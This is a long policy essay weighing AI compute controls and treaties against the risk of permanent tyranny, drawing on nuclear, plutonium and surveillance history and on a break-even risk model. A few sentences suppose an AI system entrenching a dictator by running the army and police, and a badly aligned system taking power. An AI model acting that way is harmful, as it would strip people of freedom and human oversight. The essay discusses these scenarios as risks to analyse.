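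If bargaining fails, Plan A relies on mutual compute destruction. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. Evidence of dangerous AI progress would be much less clear. The critic compares the situation to one in which governments learned of a nuclear launch only when a panel of quarrelsome experts agreed that one had probably happened.

A government might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Suppose losing them would shrink the American economy by 30 per cent and the Chinese economy by 10 per cent. China would be poorer but stronger relative to the United States, so its leaders might be tempted to destroy the chips during some other conflict. An attack could also happen by mistake. If the chance of that were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be about 18 per cent.

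Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A government that expected to lose its chips might strike or seize the other side's first. Friedman also reports that the project itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

The checks also would not remove the need for trust. Alexander calls Plan A's deal "trustless" because neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman objects that both governments would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes about the evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with the help of AI, notes that in Plan A's accounts of failure, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warnings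 away.

Governments could reduce these dangers by agreeing on responses short of destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous evidence. A government could ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand closer monitoring of one site, have the operator pause a cluster, or impose a partial penalty. The draft treaty includes some of these. Such steps would make a disagreement about one power reading less likely to end in the loss of both countries' data centres, though they would not settle which kinds of AI are too dangerous.

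### Safeguards that those in charge could drop

A plan with good protections can still fail if the people who carry it out ignore them. The critic describes zero data retention as completely detachable from the rest of Plan A. The threat to data centres gives each government a reason to obey the limits on AI, but the plan has no such penalty for reading citizens' conversations.

A commenter on the critique argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan with the same safety benefits that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and that they would rationally choose that one. The commenter thought only Plan S might avoid this problem. Alexander likewise worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the open-weights ban but leave out the rule that makes companies publish their methods.

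Kokotajlo replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much better than one dictator. The commenter also assumes that the people in charge all have the same interests. A president might want to read the opposition's plans, but Congress, the courts and AI companies would have reasons to object. The commenter's argument is strongest where one party or leader already controls all of these, because nobody could then insist on the version with the safeguards.

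One safeguard is that domestic regulators would not build what they regulate, just as aviation regulators do not build aircraft. Carlsmith finds this separation reassuring. Such an agency would have no product to protect and no powerful model of its own, so a leader who took control of it would gain a veto over AI but not an obedient AI workforce. It would still depend on companies for much of its information, and might become too deferential to them. Plan A would leave rival countries to regulate their own companies, since foreign staff might pass on secrets. That removes the need for a powerful world agency, but leaves no independent body to settle disagreements between national regulators.

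Governments could also reduce how many decisions officials make case by case. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors accepts that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than today, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to behave badly. The author points to the plan's use of cap and trade, in which a government limits the total and lets companies trade permits within it. Officials would then have less opportunity to reward friends and punish opponents, provided they didn't control who received the permits at the start. The author admits that such a system is harder to design for limits on algorithms.

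A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so supporters have to win a new vote instead of critics having to show that the restriction is no longer necessary. Legislators might still renew the powers out of habit or during a scare, and the taps and off-switches would remain in place after the law expired unless it also required their removal. An expiry date also gives each side in a rivalry a reason to prepare for the race that could follow. Governments could deal with part of the problem by setting different terms for different powers. For example, access to users' data might expire every year, while the limit on training stayed in force until both sides agreed to lift it.

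Authority can also be divided, so that no single office keeps the register, reads the data from the taps and controls the off-switches. Buterin's soft pause would divide control of the off-switch among three bodies. But a veto shared by the United States and China does little to protect a citizen whose own government is misusing the data. To protect that citizen, officials would need an independent court's permission before looking at anything that could identify a user. Courts can provide this protection only in countries where they can refuse the government.

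Rivalry between governments might sometimes help protect privacy. In one commenter's example, several European governments use the same AI service for state secrets, and each demands proof that the others aren't reading its secrets. Ordinary customers could then benefit from the same audits. The critic doubted that foreigners would get access to such a service, or that governments would compete very hard to offer privacy.

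Plan A's main safeguard is public transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises its purpose as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Under Plan A, the evidence behind every ban would also be public, so outsiders could check whether the regulators had acted reasonably. This would make it much harder to disguise a political decision as a safety measure. It wouldn't reveal that an intelligence agency was secretly reading users' conversations, because published training methods don't record who has looked at the data from the monitoring devices. Engineers could reduce that risk by publishing the devices' designs and letting outside experts confirm that they can release only a pass or a fail.

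Friedman argues that China is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to this kind of openness, to independent audits and to outside limits on the Communist Party. He thinks Plan A assumes that China would become as open as the United States, and that the United States would gain China's ability to command industry. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, an outside body to settle disputes, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leaders. Governments could then see how inspectors used small powers before giving them larger ones. But people who expect superintelligence within a few years doubt there is time to build controls this gradually.

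## What earlier technology controls did to political freedom

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies many times, and none of those restrictions has led to a permanent tyranny, though some led to decades of secrecy, loyalty checks and surveillance. This record is reassuring only to the extent that the older technologies resemble AI. Most of them had fewer uses than AI, offered less to a country that broke the rules, and stayed expensive.

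### A technology that stalled while everything else went on

Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, uses the history of American nuclear power to dispute the prediction that a lasting ban on AI would need a police state. He suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. (He concedes that this is slightly unfair, since one plant begun in 1973 opened in 2016.) Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new plants no longer made financial sense. In 1973 the government had expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Economic growth probably suffered, but other industries kept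 innovating and the restrictions did not require a police state.

Heninger thinks the American rules also slowed nuclear research elsewhere, because countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need investors, skilled people, the rule of law and some hope of profit. When regulation breaks up such a cluster, it usually doesn't re-form abroad. Copying an existing invention is much easier, so he expects governments to prevent inventions more easily than they can stop them from spreading.

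His other cases include geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Authorities in China arrested a researcher who had genetically modified human beings. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them.

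The reactor case shows that a democracy can nearly stop a valuable technology with an ordinary regulator. But nobody was trying to stop reactors everywhere. France built most of its reactors while American construction was dwindling, and the US government had no reason to object. Coal and gas were good substitutes, so a country that gave up nuclear power lost some money but little security. People who want to halt AI believe that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so they could not accept a major country continuing to develop AI the way France continued to build reactors.

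Weapons are a closer match to AI because governments do care whether their rivals have them, but the record of controlling them is worse. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and kept developing them, and Heninger accepts that this is a problem for his argument.

He also accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, that finished systems are easy to copy, and that simple economic models predict huge gains for whoever adopts powerful AI. He replies that policymakers don't know they would get those gains, only that someone is promising them, as people do with every new technology. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI has become much more capable. He argues more convincingly that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically in a long pause, as money and talent moved to other industries.

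Most of the pauses he studied have lasted about 50 years, so he considers them useful evidence about a pause of a century but not one of a thousand years. He doubts that a police state would outlast ordinary rules even over a thousand years, because any institution survives only if the next generation believes it is worth keeping. A police state would collapse if its own elite stopped believing in it. This is a reason to doubt that tyranny would be permanent, but a weaker one if AI systems do the policing, because a ruler would then have fewer people to convince.

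### Atomic secrecy

The American government controlled knowledge of nuclear weapons much more harshly than it controlled reactors. Relyea (1981) writes that by August 1945 officials had reportedly investigated some 400,000 employees of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and cleared about 600 companies.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy, but *Security Classification of Information* explains that the act kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. The commission had unprecedented powers over nuclear science and technology, according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, and anyone who wanted access to its secrets had to undergo an FBI investigation.

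The Act defined a new category of secret, Restricted Data, which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production and use of their fuel. According to D'Agostino (2021), the reasoning was that the bomb posed such a singular threat to humanity that keeping it secret required a special legal category. People now make a similar argument about AI. A Physics World review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy notes that one could read the law to mean that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", whoever thinks of it. Under that reading, a private citizen could break the law by working out such information at home.

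In 1979, the U.S. government tried to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had seen no Restricted Data. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts that the government eventually dropped the case, leaving people to wonder whether the attempt to suppress his drawings had given the secret away.

The system also ended careers. In 1954 the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, because of his earlier associations with Communism. Nuclear Museum's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016) notes that he was not the first atomic scientist to come under such suspicion. It is hard to know how much nuclear controls were to blame, since congressional investigators were also pursuing Hollywood screenwriters. But officials could take away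 a clearance without a criminal trial, and a scientist who lost it could no longer do the work.

These controls did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in 1949, but they have lasted 80 years. By 2016 the wider American system of official secrets cost almost $17 billion a year. The controls are the closest American precedent for the draft treaty's ban on some AI research. They suggest that such a ban would harm people in the field and be very hard to get rid of, but that elections and courts would survive it. However, a similar law about AI training methods would affect ordinary software companies and universities, whereas hardly anyone outside the weapons programme needed to know how to build a bomb.

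### The police state that plutonium was supposed to bring

In the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission wanted power companies to recycle plutonium from used reactor fuel. About 20 pounds of plutonium is enough for a bomb, and critics thought that keeping it from terrorists would ruin American freedom. "Plutonium recycle or civil liberties? We can't have both" appeared in *Environmental Action* in 1974.

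Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, explained how controls on plutonium might reduce political freedom. Inspectors could not account for every gram, and the rules allowed an error of 0.5 per cent, so a careful employee might slowly steal enough for a weapon. The government would therefore have to watch the employees. Congress had already authorised investigations of their "character, associations, and loyalty". At a plant in Oklahoma, Kerr-McGee asked workers during mandatory lie-detector tests whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had taken part in anti-nuclear activities. It gave menial jobs to those who refused to take the tests.

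Ayres expected informers and wiretaps outside the plants. Judges would be unlikely to block the wiretaps, since they had refused none of the 816 wiretap applications in 1971 and five of 860 in 1972. If someone stole plutonium, police would have to search buildings to find it, because a well-sealed container gives little sign of what is inside. Ayres thought courts would allow searches of whole neighbourhoods and that the army might take over a threatened city. He feared an authoritarian "nuclear priesthood" in the long run.

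Plan A expects to miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips, three times the error that Ayres thought would lead to the surveillance of workers. But Ayres was arguing against using plutonium at all, because he thought freedom would suffer if it went into circulation and governments then had to police it. By that reasoning, limiting the production of AI chips is safer for civil liberties than letting them spread and watching everyone who has them.

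Two years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the debate in *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of a report on nuclear proliferation. Early critics had imagined 2,000 reactors by 2020 and more than a million plutonium workers. By 1977, officials projected that at most 20,000 workers would need security clearances in 2000. Some people still wanted Congress to reject plutonium recycling on civil-liberties grounds alone. Others thought the industry could safely expand its existing protections. A middle group would have accepted a slightly higher risk of theft to avoid the most intrusive measures, but the office doubted that the public would still accept that risk after a serious incident. It concluded that neither logic nor empirical research could settle the debate, because each view depended on a judgement about how the government and the public would behave.

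The middle group's bargain would work for AI only while a few hidden chips could do little harm, and better methods will increase the harm they can do.

The United States never found out who was right, because President Carter put off commercial plutonium recycling indefinitely in 1977 and no company took it up after President Reagan lifted the ban four years later. France has recycled plutonium in its power stations since the 1980s, with armed escorts for shipments, and remains a democracy. That is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of the fear, although the French industry is far smaller than the one the early critics imagined.

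Milder versions of these predictions came true in places. Diamond (1981) records that by 1981 American rules required nuclear facilities to be protected with physical barriers, surveillance and, when necessary, deadly force. Fifth Estate, an activist newspaper, reported that a Baltimore police unit had kept secret files on groups that opposed a nuclear plant in Maryland. The same unit had files on black elected officials, clergymen and people protesting about electricity prices. So its officers were already spying on anyone they considered a dissident, without needing nuclear security as a justification.

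### Russell's ultimatum

Days after the destruction of Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell (1945) proposed in *The Bomb and Civilization* giving an international body all the world's uranium, the sole power to make atomic bombs, and enough soldiers to guard them. He expected the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. He thought a less desirable option was for the United States to use its temporary monopoly to impose disarmament on nearly everyone else, and that if this took "one or two wars", they would be short.

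Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces how Russell's position hardened. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and he said it would probably give in. In March 1948 he offered no opinion on whether it would. That May he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the label "preventive war" and says Russell proposed a conditional threat to prevent war. The distinction matters more for Russell's reputation than for the policy because, as he said in 1959, nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

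The policy stopped making sense in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb and the West could no longer expect a quick victory. Russell later campaigned for coexistence and disarmament. In 1961 he was still calling for a world authority with "irresistible military power", but he now wanted it created by voluntary agreement rather than by ultimatum.

Nobody tried Russell's plan, so it can't show how such an authority would have treated the people under it, but it does show how a deadline can affect a humane person's judgement. Russell thought the chance to impose control would last only a few years, and this made a war seem acceptable to him. Perkins thinks Russell underestimated the possibility that the two sides would coexist. People who want to control AI before training gets cheap also believe they have a deadline, and they may be right. But they can't know whether the world would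 cope if they missed it.

### What arms-control treaties did inside their members

The treaties that governments did sign were much weaker than Russell's authority:

| Regime | How long it has held | How intrusive it is | Effect on power inside member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Inspectors check each state's own accounts of its nuclear material, with wider access in many countries since the 1990s | Little visible effect beyond the nuclear industry |
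| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspections | Almost none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants | New criminal laws, and reporting duties for a large civilian industry |
| START and New START | 1994 to 2026, with a gap from 2009 to 2011 | Officials inspect missile and bomber bases, up to 18 times a year under New START | Almost none, since only armed forces were affected |
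| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 to 2018, when the United States left | Inspectors continuously monitored uranium enrichment and watched the production of centrifuges | Little visible effect; Iran was already authoritarian |

The Iran nuclear deal was the most intrusive of these agreements and also the shortest. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits when a new American president withdrew. Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid the tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. *Introducing Plan A* takes both as warnings that an AI agreement might not last for 50 years. They are also evidence against the fear of permanent tyranny, because both agreements broke down under strain instead of becoming stricter.

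Inspectors also had little power to abuse. Non-Proliferation Treaty inspectors cannot arrest anybody and can only report a diversion of nuclear material after it has happened. Plan A would let a foreign official switch off part of a member's economy, which no treaty in the table allows.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to controlling something with many ordinary uses. Its inspectors visit companies that make plastics, pesticides and medicines, and they do not need to know who buys the products. But the treaty also required each member to make chemical weapons a crime, and American prosecutors applied the resulting statute to a domestic quarrel. They charged a Pennsylvania woman who had smeared chemicals on the door and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court, acting as an independent check on the prosecutors, unanimously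 threw out the conviction in 2014.

Cheating on any of these treaties brought fairly modest rewards, an advantage that an AI agreement would lack. A secret stock of nerve gas, for example, does not make a country rich. If governments expected a secret AI project to make a country rich, they would demand far more thorough inspections, and the treaties provide little evidence about how those inspections would affect political freedom.

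### When temporary measures stay

The pause on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, lasted less than a year. Leading biologists called for it in July 1974. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions. The American government issued safety guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. The scientists under the restriction had largely designed it, and they wanted to resume their research.

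Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became permanent, and the last reactors closed in April 2023, but it is a poor example of an emergency power that escaped control. A previous government had passed a law to phase out nuclear energy in 2002, and Chancellor Merkel had delayed the closures only a few months before the Fukushima accident. Parliament then voted for the new phase-out by a large majority, and German voters could have elected a government that reversed it.

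American surveillance law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the more worrying precedent. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing another, known as Section 215, which let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency used a secret interpretation of that section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned the details only when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020, 14 years after it was first due to expire.

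Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that how long a control lasts depends partly on who wants it to end and how much influence they have. Biologists wanted their pause to end and had the influence to end it. Most people under surveillance after 2001 did not know about it, while the agencies that used the powers valued them and argued for keeping them. Under an AI agreement, rich companies would press governments to lift the limits on training, so those limits might not last. Fewer people would oppose the monitoring equipment, and some of its supporters would be powerful, so it could well outlast the slowdown.

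### Whose cases

The choice of examples can make the record of earlier technology controls look better or worse. Heninger took many of his examples from a project that looks for technologies people successfully resisted, so failed bans rarely appear. He acknowledges that most technologies face no ban and that successful bans take a concerted effort. Writers who fear controls tend to cite scandals, and few people write about inspections that went smoothly.

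The record is also too short to rule out a moderate risk. If the world had tried ten strict control regimes, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny, the chance of seeing none would still be about 35 per cent (0.9^10). With a 5 per cent chance each, it would be about 60 per cent. Most of the regimes in the record were also much milder than the stricter proposals for AI.

Both sides leave out cases that may be more relevant than reactors. In 1983 Romania's dictatorship required people to register their typewriters with the police, who could refuse permission to anyone they considered dangerous. A typewriter, like an AI chip, has many uses, and the government was afraid of what people might write. The register gave the police another way to find critics of a dictatorship that had already been in place for decades and would fall six years later.

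Drug prohibition is missing from the comparison, though it is the closest match to a technology that anyone can produce cheaply and sell for a large profit. Most of the world's governments have cooperated on it for over 60 years. American police have used informers, wiretaps and raids on homes to enforce it, and American jails and prisons hold hundreds of thousands of people for drug offences. This enforcement has ended neither democracy nor the drug trade. If dangerous AI ever became as cheap to make as methamphetamine, the drug laws would be a better guide to enforcement than the history of nuclear power.

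## Weighing the two risks against each other

No earlier technology control has produced a permanent tyranny, and no AI system has come close to killing everyone, so comparing the two risks means estimating the chances of things that have never happened. The available estimates are poor. But anyone who supports or opposes strict controls already assumes something about these chances, and expressing those assumptions as numbers helps show which ones matter.

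### How likely is each catastrophe?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he did not think the danger came from present models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent. It also reports that Dario Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people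 survive.

These are all personal judgements. Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Journalists may also quote these people partly because their numbers are alarming, so it helps to look at surveys. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A slightly different wording raised the median to 10 per cent, which suggests many had no settled view.

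A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower figures. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting near-term events, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI before 2100, while AI specialists gave 3 per cent. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether skill at short-range prediction carries over to a question like this one.

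Far fewer people have estimated the chance of permanent tyranny. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent per century. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his own warning that the number involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

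80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent. This is the product of three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime indefinitely, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. Raising only the last guess to 20 per cent would raise the estimate to 1.25 per cent. The estimate covers every route to lasting totalitarianism, so the part due to compute controls should be smaller, unless strict controls are much more dangerous than 80,000 Hours assumed. Its newer article on extreme power concentration ranks that broader problem among the world's most pressing.

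Ordinary autocracy is very common. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and finds that the level of democracy the average person experiences has fallen to where it was in 1978. Democracy Without Borders reports that about 74 per cent of people live in autocracies, and Re: Russia puts the number in closed autocracies, the most restrictive kind, at 2.3 billion. But decline is sometimes reversible, and V-Dem lists 18 countries that are becoming more democratic, including Brazil and Poland.

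These figures matter here because most of the international proposals depend on China, a closed autocracy, and the United States, which V-Dem no longer classes as a liberal democracy, to run the controls. Either government might use its new powers for purposes other than safety. The figures don't show that any of the regimes they cover is permanent, and most autocracies are not totalitarian.

### Could a tyranny last for ever?

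Totalitarian regimes have mostly been short-lived. Hitler's lasted 12 years and the Khmer Rouge's four, and both ended in military defeat. Others softened after a leader died. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that life in China became relatively normal under Deng Xiaoping after Mao died. Popular resistance has brought down some regimes. The example of richer and freer countries has also weakened faith in totalitarian regimes among the people inside them, including their rulers.

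AI might remove several of these exits, as discussed in the case about unrestrained AI. The ruler's death, which may bring in a successor who wants something different, is the hardest to remove. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could give an AI system control of the army and police and tell it to pursue the same goals forever. Many copies of the system and error-correcting software would protect those goals from change.

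Like an AI-enabled coup, this would work only with well-aligned AI. A ruler who gave a badly aligned system control of the army might lose power to it, and fear of that could deter some people from trying.

A totalitarian regime can also end because another country defeats it or sets an example that undermines it, and a world government would rule out both. Caplan puts the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating a world government.

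An agreement between the United States and China would leave both countries, and nearly 200 others, independent. If it also stopped AI from becoming much more capable, soldiers could still refuse orders and rulers would still have to find human successors. A regime that abused such an agreement could be very oppressive, but it would have trouble making itself permanent. The danger would be much greater if the enforcement body became a world government, or if a few people kept using AI systems that everyone else had to give up. A race that one country won outright could also lead to a world government or leave a few people with sole use of the most capable AI.

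Tyranny could also become permanent in only part of the world. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which one large country uses AI to entrench its rulers while other countries stay free. A billion people and their descendants might then live under tyranny, but humanity as a whole would still have a future worth protecting.

### How bad would each outcome be?

One way to compare these outcomes is to give a good long-term future a value of 1 and extinction 0. If a tyranny leaves a future worth 0.4, it destroys 0.6 of the value that extinction would. This fraction, w, is the badness of tyranny relative to extinction.

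If humanity recovers from a tyranny, w is small. Totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million. Since 100 million is about 1.2 per cent of today's world population, w would be about 0.01 counting only deaths. This leaves out survivors' suffering, but these regimes did not destroy humanity's future.

If the tyranny is permanent, w depends on how the rulers behave. In her article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives some reasons life might be tolerable. AI could make everybody rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. She doesn't find these reasons very convincing, partly because people willing to seize power may have other bad traits. Even kind rulers could make their moral mistakes permanent, and she asks readers to imagine that the blind spots of the Romans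 or the Victorians had become policy forever.

The "Draconian measures" essay presents it as plausible that a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. If so, a future under that tyranny has negative value and w is above 1. If AI systems can suffer, an oppressive state might exploit far more of them than it has human subjects.

A small chance of the worst kind of permanent tyranny can account for much of the average w. Suppose half of permanent tyrannies would have a w of 0.5, two-fifths a w of 0.9, and the last tenth a w of 5. The average is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.5 = 1.11, and almost half of it comes from the last tenth. Someone who thinks the worst kind is impossible will reach a very different answer from someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance.

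### A break-even rule

Compute controls do more good than harm if:

a > w × (t1 − t2) + d

Here a is the reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points. The controls add t1 to the chance of permanent tyranny and remove t2 from it, for example by stopping one company or country from winning the race. The harm from delaying AI's benefits is d, expressed as the increase in extinction risk that would be equally bad.

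Suppose the risk without controls is 10 per cent, Hubinger's figure, and that controls delay superintelligence by five years and cut this risk by a quarter, to 7.5 per cent, so a is 2.5. Suppose they also create a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny and prevent a 0.5 per cent chance of it, and that tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, so w is 1. Carlsmith's figure for the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 points a year, so d is 0.5 for the five-year delay.

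The right-hand side is 1 × (2 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 2. The controls avert 2.5 points of risk and add 2, so they reduce total risk by half a point.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If the AI risk is 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey, cutting it by a quarter averts only 1.25 points, and the controls do more harm than good. They break even at an AI risk of 8 per cent. At an AI risk of 10 per cent, they stop being worthwhile if t1 rises above 2.5 per cent or if w rises above about 1.33. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would reduce a to about 0.1 points, which is less than the harm from delay, so the controls would do more harm than good even if they carried no risk of tyranny.

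The next table shows the net benefit in percentage points when the controls still avert 2.5 points of AI risk:

| | t1 = 1% | t1 = 2% | t1 = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w = 0.5** | +1.75 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| **w = 1** | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| **w = 2** | +1 | −1 | −5 |

If the controls averted 5 points instead, every figure would rise by 2.5, and only the bottom-right figure would stay negative. So someone who expects controls to work very well can accept quite a large risk of tyranny, but hardly anyone should accept that risk if they expect the controls to barely work.

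The critics' position depends heavily on t1 being larger than t2. If controls created a 0.3 per cent chance of tyranny but prevented a 1 per cent chance, they would be worth a five-year delay even if they did not reduce the risk of extinction. The 2 per cent in the main example is more than six times 80,000 Hours' estimate for all routes combined. A supporter of controls would probably call 2 per cent far too high, while Matthew Barnett might call it too low for a ban that lasts for decades.

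### Where the rule misleads

The quantities in the rule depend on one another. If alignment is easy, controls avert little risk of extinction, but whoever wins an uncontrolled race gets an obedient AI workforce, so t2 is larger. If alignment is hard, a is larger and t2 is smaller. Political decline also affects two of the quantities. A government that ignores its courts is more likely to abuse a chip register, which raises t1, and it may also be less careful about AI safety, which would lower a.

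The published estimates don't fit the rule very well either. Hubinger's covers a decade, 80,000 Hours' covers a century and Caplan's covers a millennium. Hubinger's 10 per cent may also allow for some chance that governments intervene, whereas *a* is the difference between a world with controls and a world without them. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate that difference for a particular design.

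A result of half a point looks much more exact than it is. If a and t1 could each be three times larger or smaller than in the example, the net benefit could be anywhere from about minus 5 to plus 7 points. The rule is useful for working out what someone would have to believe to favour controls, but not for judging whether that belief is justified.

It also leaves out some important effects, such as a war over enforcement or an epidemic that a terrorist starts with AI's help. And it compares controls with no controls, when governments could choose among many designs, each of which needs its own calculation. Buterin's soft pause, for example, would probably avert less AI risk than the draft treaty and create less risk of tyranny.

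### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the harm from delay. He considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

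His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

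The more useful model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

p0 is the initial risk, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

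Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the initial risk is 10 per cent, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because a year of waiting would reduce the AI risk by only about 1 percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die before they could benefit. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best choice under the formula is to wait about nine years and then launch, even though a 19 per cent risk remains.

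Bostrom argues that people who care less about the distant future, or who value a fortieth extra year of life more than a thousandth, should wait longer, while people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. So he favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years.

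The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for accelerating AI, and he calls accelerating it in present circumstances abhorrent. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he adds in the forum version that an overall verdict would have to include other important factors.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. With that rate in the formula, an initial risk of 10 per cent justifies a wait of nearly five years instead of none. The lower rate suits a short delay better, but it would become too low over several decades as today's population aged.

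The economist Chad Jones considers a related problem in his 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma", in which a planner must decide when to switch off AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In his basic example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at six times what a person consumes in that year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 per cent of consumption and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so the planner keeps the AI running.

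As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the value of extra money falls fairly slowly, that takes 40 years, and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out first. If it falls faster, the planner stops after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. Bostrom notes that the planner will accept much more risk if AI also makes people live longer.

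Jones's result therefore depends mainly on how much people would benefit from more wealth, which is partly a matter of values. Caution makes more sense for people who are already well off.

### How much future people count

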